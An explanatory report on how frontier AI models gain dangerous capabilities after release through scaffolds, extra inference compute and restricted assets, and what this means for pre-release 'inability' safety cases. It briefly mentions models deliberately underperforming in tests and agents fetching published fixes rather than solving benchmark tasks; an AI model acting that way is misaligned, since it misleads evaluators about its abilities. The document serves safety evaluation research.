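# Detecting dangerous capability gains in AI models after release

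## What a test before release can and cannot establish

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as knowledge and skill that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. They use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what protections. But a released model stays in use for months or years, and in that time people learn to get more out of it. They write better software around it, give it more computing time per problem, or connect it to data that the testers never had. A model that failed a test in spring can pass the same test in autumn even though nobody has changed the model. To detect such gains, one must first know what the original test established.

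### Models, systems and tests

A *model* is a trained network, a very large set of numbers that turns an input such as text into an output. People almost always use it as part of a *system*, such as a chatbot or coding assistant, which combines the model with instructions, filters, search tools, stored documents and other software. The *scaffold* is the part of that software that lets the model plan, use tools, keep notes or work with copies of itself.

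One model can be used in thousands of systems, and it performs better in some than in others. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example from computer security in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. In one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. Inside a new scaffold from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that omits how the testers set up the model is a claim about only one testing configuration.

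A *dangerous capability evaluation* is a structured test of whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could lead to severe harm. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the British government's testing, describes several kinds. Question sets require the fewest resources. A model answers questions in a field such as chemistry, and another model grades the answers against experts' marking schemes. In agent tasks, the model works inside a scaffold on a job with many steps, such as finding a hidden string of characters (the "flag") in a target computer. Experts also probe models directly, and in human uplift studies researchers compare people who use the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. Automated tests take a few days, and the most thorough expert work takes several weeks. The institute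 warns against drawing strong conclusions from the automated tests alone.

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools, extra computing time or further training. A low score can come from a clumsy prompt or a missing tool as easily as from a weak model. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what a better-equipped user could. The AI Security Institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to come close to the most a well-motivated actor could elicit.

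A score also means little until the testers state a *threat model*, which is an account of who might cause harm, with what resources and by what steps. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger protection, such as the ability to help someone with a basic technical background make and use a chemical weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry report, describes how developers decide whether a model has reached a threshold. They may simulate a long stretch of an attack, or test for one skill that experts consider the bottleneck. Often they just check that the new model scores lower than an older one they already judged safe. This is quick, but it carries over any mistake the developer made about the older model.

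### The inability argument

In several industries, engineers have to write a *safety case*, a document arguing that a plant or vehicle is safe enough to run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety Cases* (2024) sorted the arguments an AI developer could make into four kinds, ordered by how powerful the AI is. The argument for the least powerful systems, called inability, is that the system cannot cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. The other three are for systems that might be able to do great harm, and they rely on controls, on the system's good behaviour or on the word of trusted AI advisers.

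An *inability argument* is the argument that a model is safe to release because well-equipped testers could not get it to do the dangerous thing. For a given actor and capability, it has three premises.

1. The testers' setup was at least as strong as any that a relevant actor will have.
2. In that setup the model stayed below the capability threshold.
3. Premise 1 will stay true for as long as the model is in use.

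Conclusion: the model does not give that actor the capability.

Premise 1 covers the time of release, and premise 3 extends it to later dates. The argument requires "at least as strong" to mean that the testers' setup can draw out everything the actor's setup could. But setups can't be ranked on a single scale. A company's testers may have a hundred times as much computing power as an intruder and still lack a database that the intruder owns. Premise 1 is then false for any task whose outcome depends on that database.

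In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) apply the argument to cyberattacks, with the top claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They divide attacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models that each specify a threat actor, a way of doing harm and a target. In their main example, a person without technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, and the threshold is the ability of the next most skilled actor, a "cybersecurity apprentice". Testers can't run the real attack, so they use capture-the-flag challenges as proxy tasks and compare the results with what amateurs and apprentices score without the model. Premise 2 holds if the model cannot raise the amateur to the apprentice's level, provided that the challenges are good proxies for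 real attacks.

Premise 1 in the template is that the testers did not underestimate the model, either through lack of effort or because the model deliberately underperformed. Limited elicitation may be enough when the concern is amateurs, but for sophisticated attackers the testers should keep trying new prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning (further training on narrow material) until the returns diminish. Goemans and colleagues note that even this could fall short, because some people have reasons to keep their improvements secret, and a state may hold a private database of software flaws that would make better training material than anything the testers have. For both cases, they propose setting the threshold conservatively, so that some rise in real-world performance does no harm. That works if the rise is smaller than the margin, but the testers have little basis for estimating the rise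 from a database they have never seen.

The template is less explicit about premise 3. It requires monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case and a plan for taking the model offline, but it links these requirements to novel attacks. For conventional attacks, it mainly relies on evaluators to keep watching leaderboards and developer forums for new elicitation methods. Goemans and colleagues add that a developer cannot effectively take an open-source model offline, because people copy and redistribute it, so the developer has to look further ahead when making the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes the safety case in other industries as a document that engineers ordinarily maintain from the start of development until they decommission the system.

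Developers sometimes give little support for premise 1. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's published policy 50% on this point because the policy listed sensible methods, such as fine-tuning and tool use, but offered no evidence that they match what attackers would do. Part of the difficulty is identifying the relevant actors. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) call the existing frameworks for anticipating misuse immature, particularly for systems whose abilities depend on prompting, tools and the software around them.

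Premise 2 has become hard to defend for the strongest models. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reported that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Those tests do not show that the risk is high either. An extensive laboratory trial did not settle the question, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. In cases like this, the company applies the stricter safeguards as a precaution and so in effect gives up the inability argument for that capability.

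### Three cases

Suppose a model has stayed clearly below a threshold for hacking, and its developer has released it based on the inability argument.

A month later, an independent programmer publishes a scaffold that doubles the model's score, so premise 3 fails. If the testers had the strongest setup in existence on the day of release, premises 1 and 2 were true then, and the decision may have been reasonable. If someone was already using the scaffold privately at release, premise 1 was false from the start. The GPT-4 Turbo result shows how large such a jump can be, although it comes from an old model and a benchmark that covers one kind of flaw. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warned of a related route, in which a model gains ability by using models released later as tools.

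Suppose a government ministry connects the model to secret records of undisclosed software flaws, which it already held when the model was released. Premise 1 was then false for the ministry, and for anyone who could steal the records, even before it made the connection. The conclusion about an amateur hacker still stands. The developer could fairly defend the release by saying that the ministry was never in the threat model, but then the argument reaches no conclusion about the ministry, and nobody can cite the test as evidence that the ministry's system falls below the threshold. If the ministry had gathered the records only after the release, the failure would be in premise 3.

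In the last case, the testers gave the model ten attempts at each task, while a user gives it fifty. Premise 1 fails here, because anyone with a modest budget could assemble a stronger setup. Premise 2 holds, because the low score was correct for the setup that produced it, even though it misled everyone. Suppose the model succeeds at a hard task in 5% of independent attempts. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the testers will more often than not record that the model cannot do the task. Over fifty attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, and one success is enough for an attacker who can tell at once when a break-in has worked.

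Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which a model answers many times and the tester keeps the best answer. The company thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models' capabilities was low, and it began to track such gaps.

After any of these failures, the developer no longer has a reason to believe the conclusion, and only a new test or other evidence can provide one. The failures do not themselves make the model dangerous. The new scaffold may leave it well short of the threshold, and the secret records may be useless to it.

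### Why a success proves more than a failure

If a model finds and exploits a flaw once, it can do so in at least one setup, and later failures don't change that. Barnett and Thiergart describe demonstrated abilities as a lower bound on what a model can do. But the success has to be genuine. Testers get inflated results if they tune their prompts and scaffolds on the tasks they later score, so the AI Security Institute uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring. Success at a proxy task also proves only that the model can do that task, and it takes further argument to show that the model could carry out a real attack.

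A claim that a model lacks a capability is much broader than a claim that it has one, because it covers every setup the actor could assemble, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Testers have tried only a handful. The inability argument bridges this gap with the premises that the testers' setup is at least as strong as the actor's and will remain so. If these premises hold, a failure in the testers' setup also applies to every weaker setup, without anyone having to test each one. Without them, a failure shows only that one team, with certain tools and a certain amount of time, did not get the result.

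Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on a model's abilities, because there is no principled way to tell when testers have elicited everything the model can do. For misuse by people, though, they think it is enough for testers to be better than the attackers at finding its abilities. Testers may have advantages, such as versions of the model without safety training, but they lose most of these if the model's weights are leaked or published. It is also hard to judge whether testers are better than a state, since states keep their abilities secret. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of the time would miss something important.

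This view is closer to the developers' than it looks. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls a model's absolute ceiling "an increasingly elusive target" and proposes that developers instead ask what an actor with given resources can elicit over a given timespan. A timespan would give premise 3 the end date it now lacks. A developer may be able to defend the claim that no amateur will reach the threshold within six months, and that claim also sets the latest date for the next test.

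### Agent systems and classified networks

The question has become more pressing as people build released models into larger systems that the models' developers did not design. Goemans and colleagues point out that most such systems add little to what the model can already do, but a few add a great deal. One of their examples is Big Sleep, which joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger and became the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software flaw. Another is a complex scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Anthropic's coding tool in 2025. Once people know how to build a scaffold, the method spreads freely, so premise 3 can fail for many actors at about the same time.

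Released models are also entering networks that most testers cannot see. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) reported on 1 May 2026 that eight companies had agreed to deploy their AI on the US military's classified networks. The Defense Department named OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among them. The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, which handle secret data, and at Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) calls a semi-official term. The Decoder described further plans to let companies train versions of their models on classified data, which models could previously only read.

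Access to secrets does not by itself make a system more capable. A former Pentagon official told Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that the military's version of Claude worked more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes another official who gets as much done in 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home as in four hours on government systems. The same official complained that they could not build agents on GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified platform, although the War Department counts hundreds of thousands of agents there. A model on a government network may therefore have worse supporting software than the public has and better data than any tester had, and a test before release cannot establish which difference matters more.

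## Capability gains that do not come from a better model

A developer makes a language model in two stages. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict a very large collection of text. In *post-training*, the developer teaches it to follow instructions and, in recent models, to reason at length through hard problems. The model's parameters then normally stay fixed, and running it to get answers (*inference*) does not change them. In a 2026 position paper, Goemans and colleagues use the term *non-model gain* for a rise in capability that comes from neither pre-training nor standard post-training. They distinguish three kinds by what someone adds to the model.

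An *inference gain* comes from using more computing power while the model is answering or acting, for example by letting it reason for longer or try many times. A *systems gain* comes from scaffolds, tools, prompting or narrow fine-tuning. An *asset gain* comes from combining the model with a *restricted asset*, which is something its developers and testers did not have, such as classified records.

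| | Inference gain | Systems gain | Asset gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone adds | Computing power for each task | Prompts, tools, a scaffold or narrow fine-tuning | Data, expertise, hardware or access that few actors hold |
| Who can add it | Anyone who can pay for the extra use | Anyone with the skill to build the system, then anyone who copies it | Only the holder of the asset |
| What it costs | A charge that recurs with every task | Mostly a one-off cost in labour and testing, though some scaffolds also make each task dearer | Perhaps little for the holder, while others may be unable to buy the asset at all |
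| How fast it spreads | The technique spreads quickly, but the budget does not | Quickly, once someone publishes the method | Slowly, unless the asset leaks |

Real improvements often combine these kinds of gain. If a program collects a hundred answers from a model and picks the best, generating the answers is extra inference, but the component that picks is part of the system. If a ministry fine-tunes a model on secret records, it applies a public method to data that others don't have. If another actor with the same money and skill could not reproduce an improvement, at least part of it is an asset gain. When a developer retrains a model to reason for longer, the retraining is a model gain, even though users see only a model that takes more time. Goemans and colleagues expect further kinds of gain from robot bodies, models that learn during use, and large numbers of interacting AI systems.

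### Why the gains do not simply add up

Capability on a given task can be written as a function of four things:

P = f(M, B, S, A)

Performance can be written as P = f(M, B, S, A), where M is the model, B the computing budget, S the system around the model, including any scaffold, and A the assets it can use. A non-model gain is f(M, B′, S′, A′) − f(M, B, S, A), the change in performance when the model stays the same and other inputs change. A test before release measures performance at only one or a few combinations of these inputs. How much each input adds depends on the others, so testers can't measure the gain from a scaffold once and apply it to every later model.

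Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in several scaffolds, which many researchers call harnesses. On a benchmark of 63 hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 and GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in the scaffold OpenHands. In a leaner scaffold called PI, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. Switching from OpenHands to PI thus lowered Claude's score by 17 tasks and raised GPT's by 7, so PI's effect depends on the model. Part of the reason is that PI sets no default time limit on commands, so a command that hangs leaves the model waiting without an error message. GPT set its own limits on most of its commands.

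The model also determines how much a bigger computing budget helps. Goemans and colleagues note that extra inference did little for earlier models, but helps more now that models are trained with reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and receive rewards for success. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), heavy training of this kind often leads models to write longer responses, which are associated with better results.

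The benefit of a larger budget also depends on the scaffold. A model can use a budget of ten million tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) only if the scaffold condenses earlier work when the model's working memory fills up. Some scaffolds waste the budget by ending runs early. In the study by Li and colleagues, the scaffold PI ended the run when a model reached its output limit in the middle of a turn, while another scaffold, openJiuwen, prompted the model to continue. openJiuwen resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them went on to score above zero.

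A developer who measured systems gains on last year's model therefore can't assume that this year's model will gain the same amount. It could gain more or less.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A rise of seven points on a maths test may be worth more or less than a rise of seven points on a coding test. To compare enhancements, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them all into one unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. This is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. One takes a model trained with compute C and measures its performance with the enhancement. One then estimates C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to perform as well. The formula is:

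CEG = C′ / C

Suppose every tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points on some benchmark. A model scores 40%, and a new scaffold raises its score to 47%. To gain those 7 points by training alone, the developer would need 10^(7/10), or about 5, times the compute, so the compute-equivalent gain is 5. Now suppose a tenfold increase adds only 2 points on a second benchmark. The same 7-point rise there gives a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(7/2), or about 3,200. The scaffold added the same number of points on both benchmarks, and the second figure is larger only because extra training compute adds fewer points on that benchmark.

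Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and often had too few data points to fit such a line. In those cases they used a lower bound: if a small model with the enhancement beats a large model without it, the gain is at least the ratio of the large model's training compute to the small model's. Toolformer, a model that learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those questions was more than 20-fold. Toolformer gained almost nothing on translation, although it had a translation tool.

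The paper sorted enhancements into five types. The table gives one example of each.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Computing cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | About 10 times |
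| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | A trained checker picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | About 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 in science, over 67 in maths | About 10% | Unchanged |

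Epoch AI, a research organisation that collaborated on the study, puts the typical gain at 5 to 30 on relevant benchmarks. The one-time cost was less than 10% of the cost of pre-training in every case, and often less than 0.1%.

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, and some were doubtful even at the time. The estimate of 9 for step-by-step reasoning came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training for its size. This made step-by-step reasoning look more effective relative to scaling. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with models that were probably better trained, they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven datasets and a meaningless value on an eighth. The unit also cannot be used when a bare model cannot do the task at all, as with many agent tasks, because no amount of compute then serves as C′. Gains from several enhancements probably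 do not multiply. Later researchers kept the idea in a looser form. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain from a better training method as a function of scale instead of a fixed number.

### The factor of 1,000

Citing the 2023 paper, Goemans and colleagues write that specialised datasets can bring improvements equivalent to a 1,000-fold increase in pre-training compute. This is the only number they give for asset gain, and it matters because such assets are restricted, which makes direct measurements hard to obtain.

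The estimate in the 2023 paper closest to 1,000 is 1,700, for Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google researchers fine-tuned on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers. The researchers kept the symbols in mathematical formulas, which ordinary text cleaning strips out. The estimate applies only to the mathematics benchmark MATH and comes from a fitted line like the one in the worked example. Davidson and colleagues caution that some values from this fit seem implausibly high. The firmer result is that Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat the original PaLM with 540 billion, a gain of more than 67. On two easier benchmarks, the fit gives a gain of only 5.

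The paper also reports larger gains, but they have other causes. A gain of more than 2,000 on two maths benchmarks combines the effects of the cleaned data and a majority vote over many answers. A gain of more than 3,900 for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, is based on how often people preferred its answers, which its developers had trained it to maximise.

None of these cases involved restricted data. Minerva is a systems gain in the taxonomy of Goemans and colleagues, because other developers could have cleaned scientific papers in the same way. Its fine-tuning also took substantial compute, about a tenth as much as PaLM's pre-training. The evidence supports the claim that well-prepared material in a narrow field can help a model far more than its volume would suggest, but it does not show how much a classified archive would add.

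### What more computing power buys

Some small models have caught up with larger ones by using more compute at inference. Goemans and colleagues cite Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters that anyone can download. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting when used with a technique that repeatedly merges the model's own candidate answers into better ones. They also cite DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model that beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks while using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

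The AI Security Institute (AISI) has made a broader measurement. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger budgets than evaluators usually allow, let them submit answers repeatedly and condensed their earlier work when it grew too long. The results varied widely:

- On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average. The test used only 12 problems, and the gain differed greatly between models.
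- On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points.
- On HealthBench, which covers medical conversations, more than six hundred times the usual budget added 0.3 points.
- On SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens also added 0.3 points, but this did not even double a budget that was already large.

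These results matter most for the inability argument in computer security. McFadyen and colleagues used the institute's tests of ten models on 71 hacking challenges, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models were still improving at that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens could expect better results.

A model also gains more when it can find out that it has failed. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 9.3 points when the model got no feedback and 25.2 points when it learned whether each answer was correct. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes the same pattern in earlier research. With a perfect checker, the share of unsolved tasks keeps falling as the model makes more attempts. When a majority vote or a learned scoring model picks the answer, the gains tend to level off. A hacker often gets near-perfect feedback because a break-in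 either works or fails. Someone designing a pathogen would need laboratory work to get comparable feedback, so the results for hacking probably overstate what extra computing power alone would do in biology.

The benefit of spending more on reasoning is less certain in research work. *TasteVal* (2026) tested how efficiently models choose and run machine-learning experiments. A setup that spent more on Claude Opus 5's reasoning made the model 1.38 times as efficient as it was at its highest ordinary setting, and raised the total cost by 53%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra spending may not have improved efficiency.

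### Big Sleep

The best-known example of a capability gain from the tools around a model is Big Sleep, an agent that finds security flaws. Google DeepMind developed it with Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, and it grew out of the Naptime project. Big Sleep's code browser and debugger let the model trace a suspected flaw through a program and check it by running the code.

ITPro's *Google’s Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* reported in 2024 that Google believed Big Sleep's discovery was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety bug in widely used software. Google acknowledged that other AI tools had already found other types of flaw. Goemans and colleagues make a broader claim, calling Big Sleep the first such agent to find an unknown flaw.

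Big Sleep's 2025 discovery of a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, is harder to classify. According to The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, Google said that only attackers had known of the flaw. Techzine reported that Google's threat intelligence team had seen signs that someone was preparing to exploit it, that the team could not find the cause, and that years of automated and manual checks had missed the flaw. Google Cloud credited the agent and that intelligence together. Someone who copied Big Sleep's software would get the systems gain but not Google's information about attackers' activity. The discovery is therefore partly an asset gain, and the public record does not show how much each part contributed.

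### Comparing scaffolds on one model

Big Sleep is a single success with a purpose-built system. To learn how much scaffolds matter in general, researchers hold the model fixed and change the software around it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects cases in which switching scaffolds cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, Epoch AI found differences between scaffolds of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

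But most such comparisons rest on a single run of each combination, and scores vary by chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, checked for this by running seven models in three widely used coding scaffolds, then repeating runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a median of 13% of tasks changed outcome, both when the scaffold was switched and when the same scaffold was run again. On a larger set of tasks, the results ruled out a true gap of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between scaffolds.

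There were exceptions. With one Qwen model, the scaffold OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two, apparently because it did not continue answers that the output limit had cut off. With a DeepSeek model on the hardest tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than one of the others.

Liu and Han also describe errors that can be mistaken for systems gains. In their early runs, the agents had web access, and in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen trials they fetched the published fix instead of working it out. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. They also cite an earlier comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A gap like this undermines a study that ranks scaffolds, and it shows that safety testers could underestimate a model by 50 points if they connect it badly.

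Other recent work has found both small and large differences between scaffolds. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran three models on 36 AI research tasks, and each model's best result out of three attempts varied by at most 0.035 across scaffolds. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) tested agents on long workflows in several languages. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 69.8% of them in one scaffold and 92.3% in another, while GLM-5.1's success rate hardly changed across four scaffolds.

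These studies mostly compare general-purpose scaffolds with one another. They show how far off a tester's estimate of a model's capability might be if the tester picks one popular scaffold over another, but they don't establish an upper bound on what a team could gain by building a system for one dangerous task, as Google did with Big Sleep.

### How much unused capability is left?

One objection to worrying about non-model gains is that the base model still sets the limit, because a scaffold can organise a model's work but cannot supply reasoning the model lacks. Goemans and colleagues raise this objection themselves and concede that many of the famous demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier.

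In AISI's hacking tests, extra tokens did not make up for a weaker model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving on *The Last Ones*, a simulated attack with 32 steps, before it had used 100 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview, released about seven months later, levelled off at a much higher point. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the new model a step up from earlier frontier models. The choice of model also mattered more than the scaffold in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark that Liu and Han discuss, although most of the results came from single runs. Scores differed by 16.8 points among twelve models in one scaffold, compared with 4.9 points for one model in five scaffolds.

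This evidence shows that the model usually matters more than the choice among ordinary scaffolds, but it does not show that any particular model has reached its limit. Kimi K3, one of the models that Li and colleagues tested, solved 11% of the command-line tasks in two scaffolds and 29% in openJiuwen. Anyone who had tested it only in the first two would have had little reason to suspect that it could score higher.

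Another objection is that developers have already made the easy gains from scaffolding. Models now practise long tasks with tools during reinforcement learning, so they have learned to do much of what scaffolds once did for them. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gathered published scores on one software benchmark that fit this account. Depending on the scaffold, GPT-4o scored from 23.2% to 38.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33.6% to 53.6%. The later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The range may have narrowed partly because there is less room for improvement near the top of the scale.

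But this argument should work best for software, because a computer can check the results automatically and developers can train models on many such tasks. It is weaker for messy work without a clear measure of success. People who believe that little capability remains unused reply that testers can cautiously assume a model could do as well on messy tasks as on the tasks it practised. That is a sensible rule for testers, but it accepts that a gap may exist on messy tasks. Even on hacking challenges, which a computer can check, every model tested did better with a larger budget.

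Training also may not be able to absorb everything a scaffold does. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), models were trained to imitate a model working inside a scaffold. Those of the same size as the model they imitated performed worse than it did with the scaffold. Larger models, or models that could reason at greater length, narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also proves, given an assumption from complexity theory, that a scaffold running a search can solve problems that a model reasoning only briefly cannot. So a developer may train a larger future model to do what a current scaffold does, while the model already on the market still gains from the scaffold.

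Goemans and colleagues answer the objection about the base model differently. They argue that even if the best model still determines the most anyone can do, non-model gains increase what an actor with modest resources can do, so more people can reach a dangerous level of ability. The argument holds only if the gains are cheap enough for such actors and large enough to take them past a threshold that matters.

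The evidence suggests that systems gains cost less than inference gains. A published scaffold costs little to copy, and strong models can now write scaffolds for weak ones. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) found that the small model GPT-5.4-mini gained 0.17 in accuracy from a scaffold it wrote itself and far more from scaffolds that stronger models wrote. The best of these exploited regularities in the benchmark, so the improvement may not carry over to other work. Inference gains cost money on every attempt. In the study by Li and colleagues, some combinations cost about $20 per task, which is trivial for one attempt but expensive for thousands. An actor who needs to succeed only once can more easily afford this than a criminal business that attacks many targets.

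It is much less clear whether the gains carry anyone over a dangerous threshold. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) described growing interest in AI among criminals and state hackers, including a North Korean military group that used AI to test and validate its work. But state hackers were already capable without AI, and the report does not separate the effect of better scaffolds from that of better models. The minimum capability available to anyone also rises when a developer releases a stronger open-weight model, but that gain comes from a better model.

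On the public evidence, the base model explains most of the difference in performance between systems, and a better scaffold can usually add only a few points to a strong model's score on routine software work. Some pairings of model and scaffold gain more, and for most models nobody has yet found the point at which more computing power stops improving performance at hacking. The claim that reinforcement learning has used up the easy gains applies only to abilities that a model already has in some form. Training cannot give a model the contents of a database it has never seen, so developers cannot use the small differences between coding scaffolds or the tests with larger budgets to estimate how much a restricted asset would add.

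## Restricted assets and the people who hold them

Asset gains are the hardest non-model gains to measure from outside, because only the people who hold the asset could measure them. Secret weapons data is clearly a restricted asset, but it is less clear whether a hired expert or a trick that a company keeps to itself counts as one.

### What counts as an asset gain

Recall that f(M, B, S, A) is the performance of model M with computing budget B, system S and assets A. Let A be the assets the testers had and R the restricted asset. A holder may need new software to make use of R, such as a search tool for an archive, so each side of the comparison should use the best system that someone could build for it:

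asset gain = max over S of f(M, B, S, A + R) − max over S of f(M, B, S, A)

If the testers chose a poor scaffold, their mistake does not count towards the asset gain.

An asset R is restricted if the testers did not have it and another actor with the same money and skill could not get it, or a good substitute, within the period that the threat model covers. The second condition rules out simple oversights, such as a public database that the testers forgot to connect, because they can download it and run the test again.

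The formula compares a model that has the asset with one that lacks it. Judging the risk of harm also requires knowing what the holder could already do with the asset and no model. Suppose an intelligence agency knows of secret software flaws and can use them to break into 40 of 100 practice networks without a model. A model without access to the flaws breaks into 10, and a model with access breaks into 60. The asset gain is 50 networks, but the model adds only 20 to what the agency could already do.

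The two figures can differ even more. Goemans and colleagues list governments' decryption keys among their examples of assets. An agency with such a key can decrypt the messages using ordinary software, so for that task the asset gain is very large and the model adds nothing. The model may add a lot to a different task, such as finding the ten important messages among ten million.

### Five kinds of asset

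An asset can make a model more capable by supplying knowledge the model lacks, by giving it feedback so it can learn from trial and error, or by giving it a means of acting. Many assets do more than one of these.

| Asset | How it could raise capability | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret or controlled data | Supplies missing facts, or material for further training | Defence and intelligence agencies, some laboratories and companies |
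| Government-held expertise | Supplies unwritten knowledge and corrects the model's mistakes | Weapons laboratories and military research bodies |
| Undisclosed software flaws | Supply missing knowledge that also serves as a way into a system | Intelligence agencies, security firms, criminal groups |
| Specialised hardware and test ranges | Give realistic feedback and sometimes a means of acting | Armed forces, state laboratories, a few large companies |
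| Privileged access to systems | Gives a means of acting, and a view of the results | System operators, their staff and contractors |

Secret data can be valuable because one document contains a number that a model needs, or because thousands of records together reveal a pattern that no single record does. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) points out that large collections of genetic data could add to a model's biological ability even if they come from unregulated organisms. A collection can therefore be a restricted asset even when every item in it is harmless.

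Expertise matters most where people have learned things they never wrote down. Goemans and colleagues give advanced propulsion, stealth technology and nuclear physics as examples. Experts can also recognize when a model's answer is wrong, which is useful in fields where a computer cannot check the result.

A *cyber range* is an isolated copy of a computer network on which people can practise attacks and defences. Ranges are useful mainly because they provide feedback. In the AI Security Institute's tests, feedback made repeated attempts far more useful. A government range that closely copies a real power station would provide feedback on a task that public testers can only approximate.

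Whether privileged access counts as a capability or only an opportunity depends on how the threat model describes the task. An administrator's password does not make a model better at hacking, so if the task is to find a way into a network, the password only removes the need to do it. But if the task is to shut the network down, a model with the password can do something it could not do when tested without it. Safety thresholds that refer to real-world harm are usually closer to the second case.

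### Four doubtful cases

A chemist whom anyone could hire at the market rate is not a restricted asset, because testers can hire a similar one. Studies that measure how much a model helps people already include participants with different levels of skill. But a tester with the same money could not find a substitute for a retired weapons designer who knows unpublished results. In that case, the restricted asset is the designer's knowledge, and hiring the designer is only a way to get it.

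**A very large computing budget** produces an inference gain, even if only a handful of organisations can afford it. This report separates it from restricted assets because testers can measure performance at several smaller budgets and extend the curve, which they can't do for a database they have never seen. Goemans and colleagues consider forecasting especially promising for inference gains.

The location of the computers does not change this. Constantin (2026) reported in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that the two companies would run CoreWeave's AI cloud inside data centres accredited for highly sensitive intelligence. Ordinary processors in a guarded building give a model no new ability by themselves, but they let an agency use the model on its secret data, which is the restricted asset.

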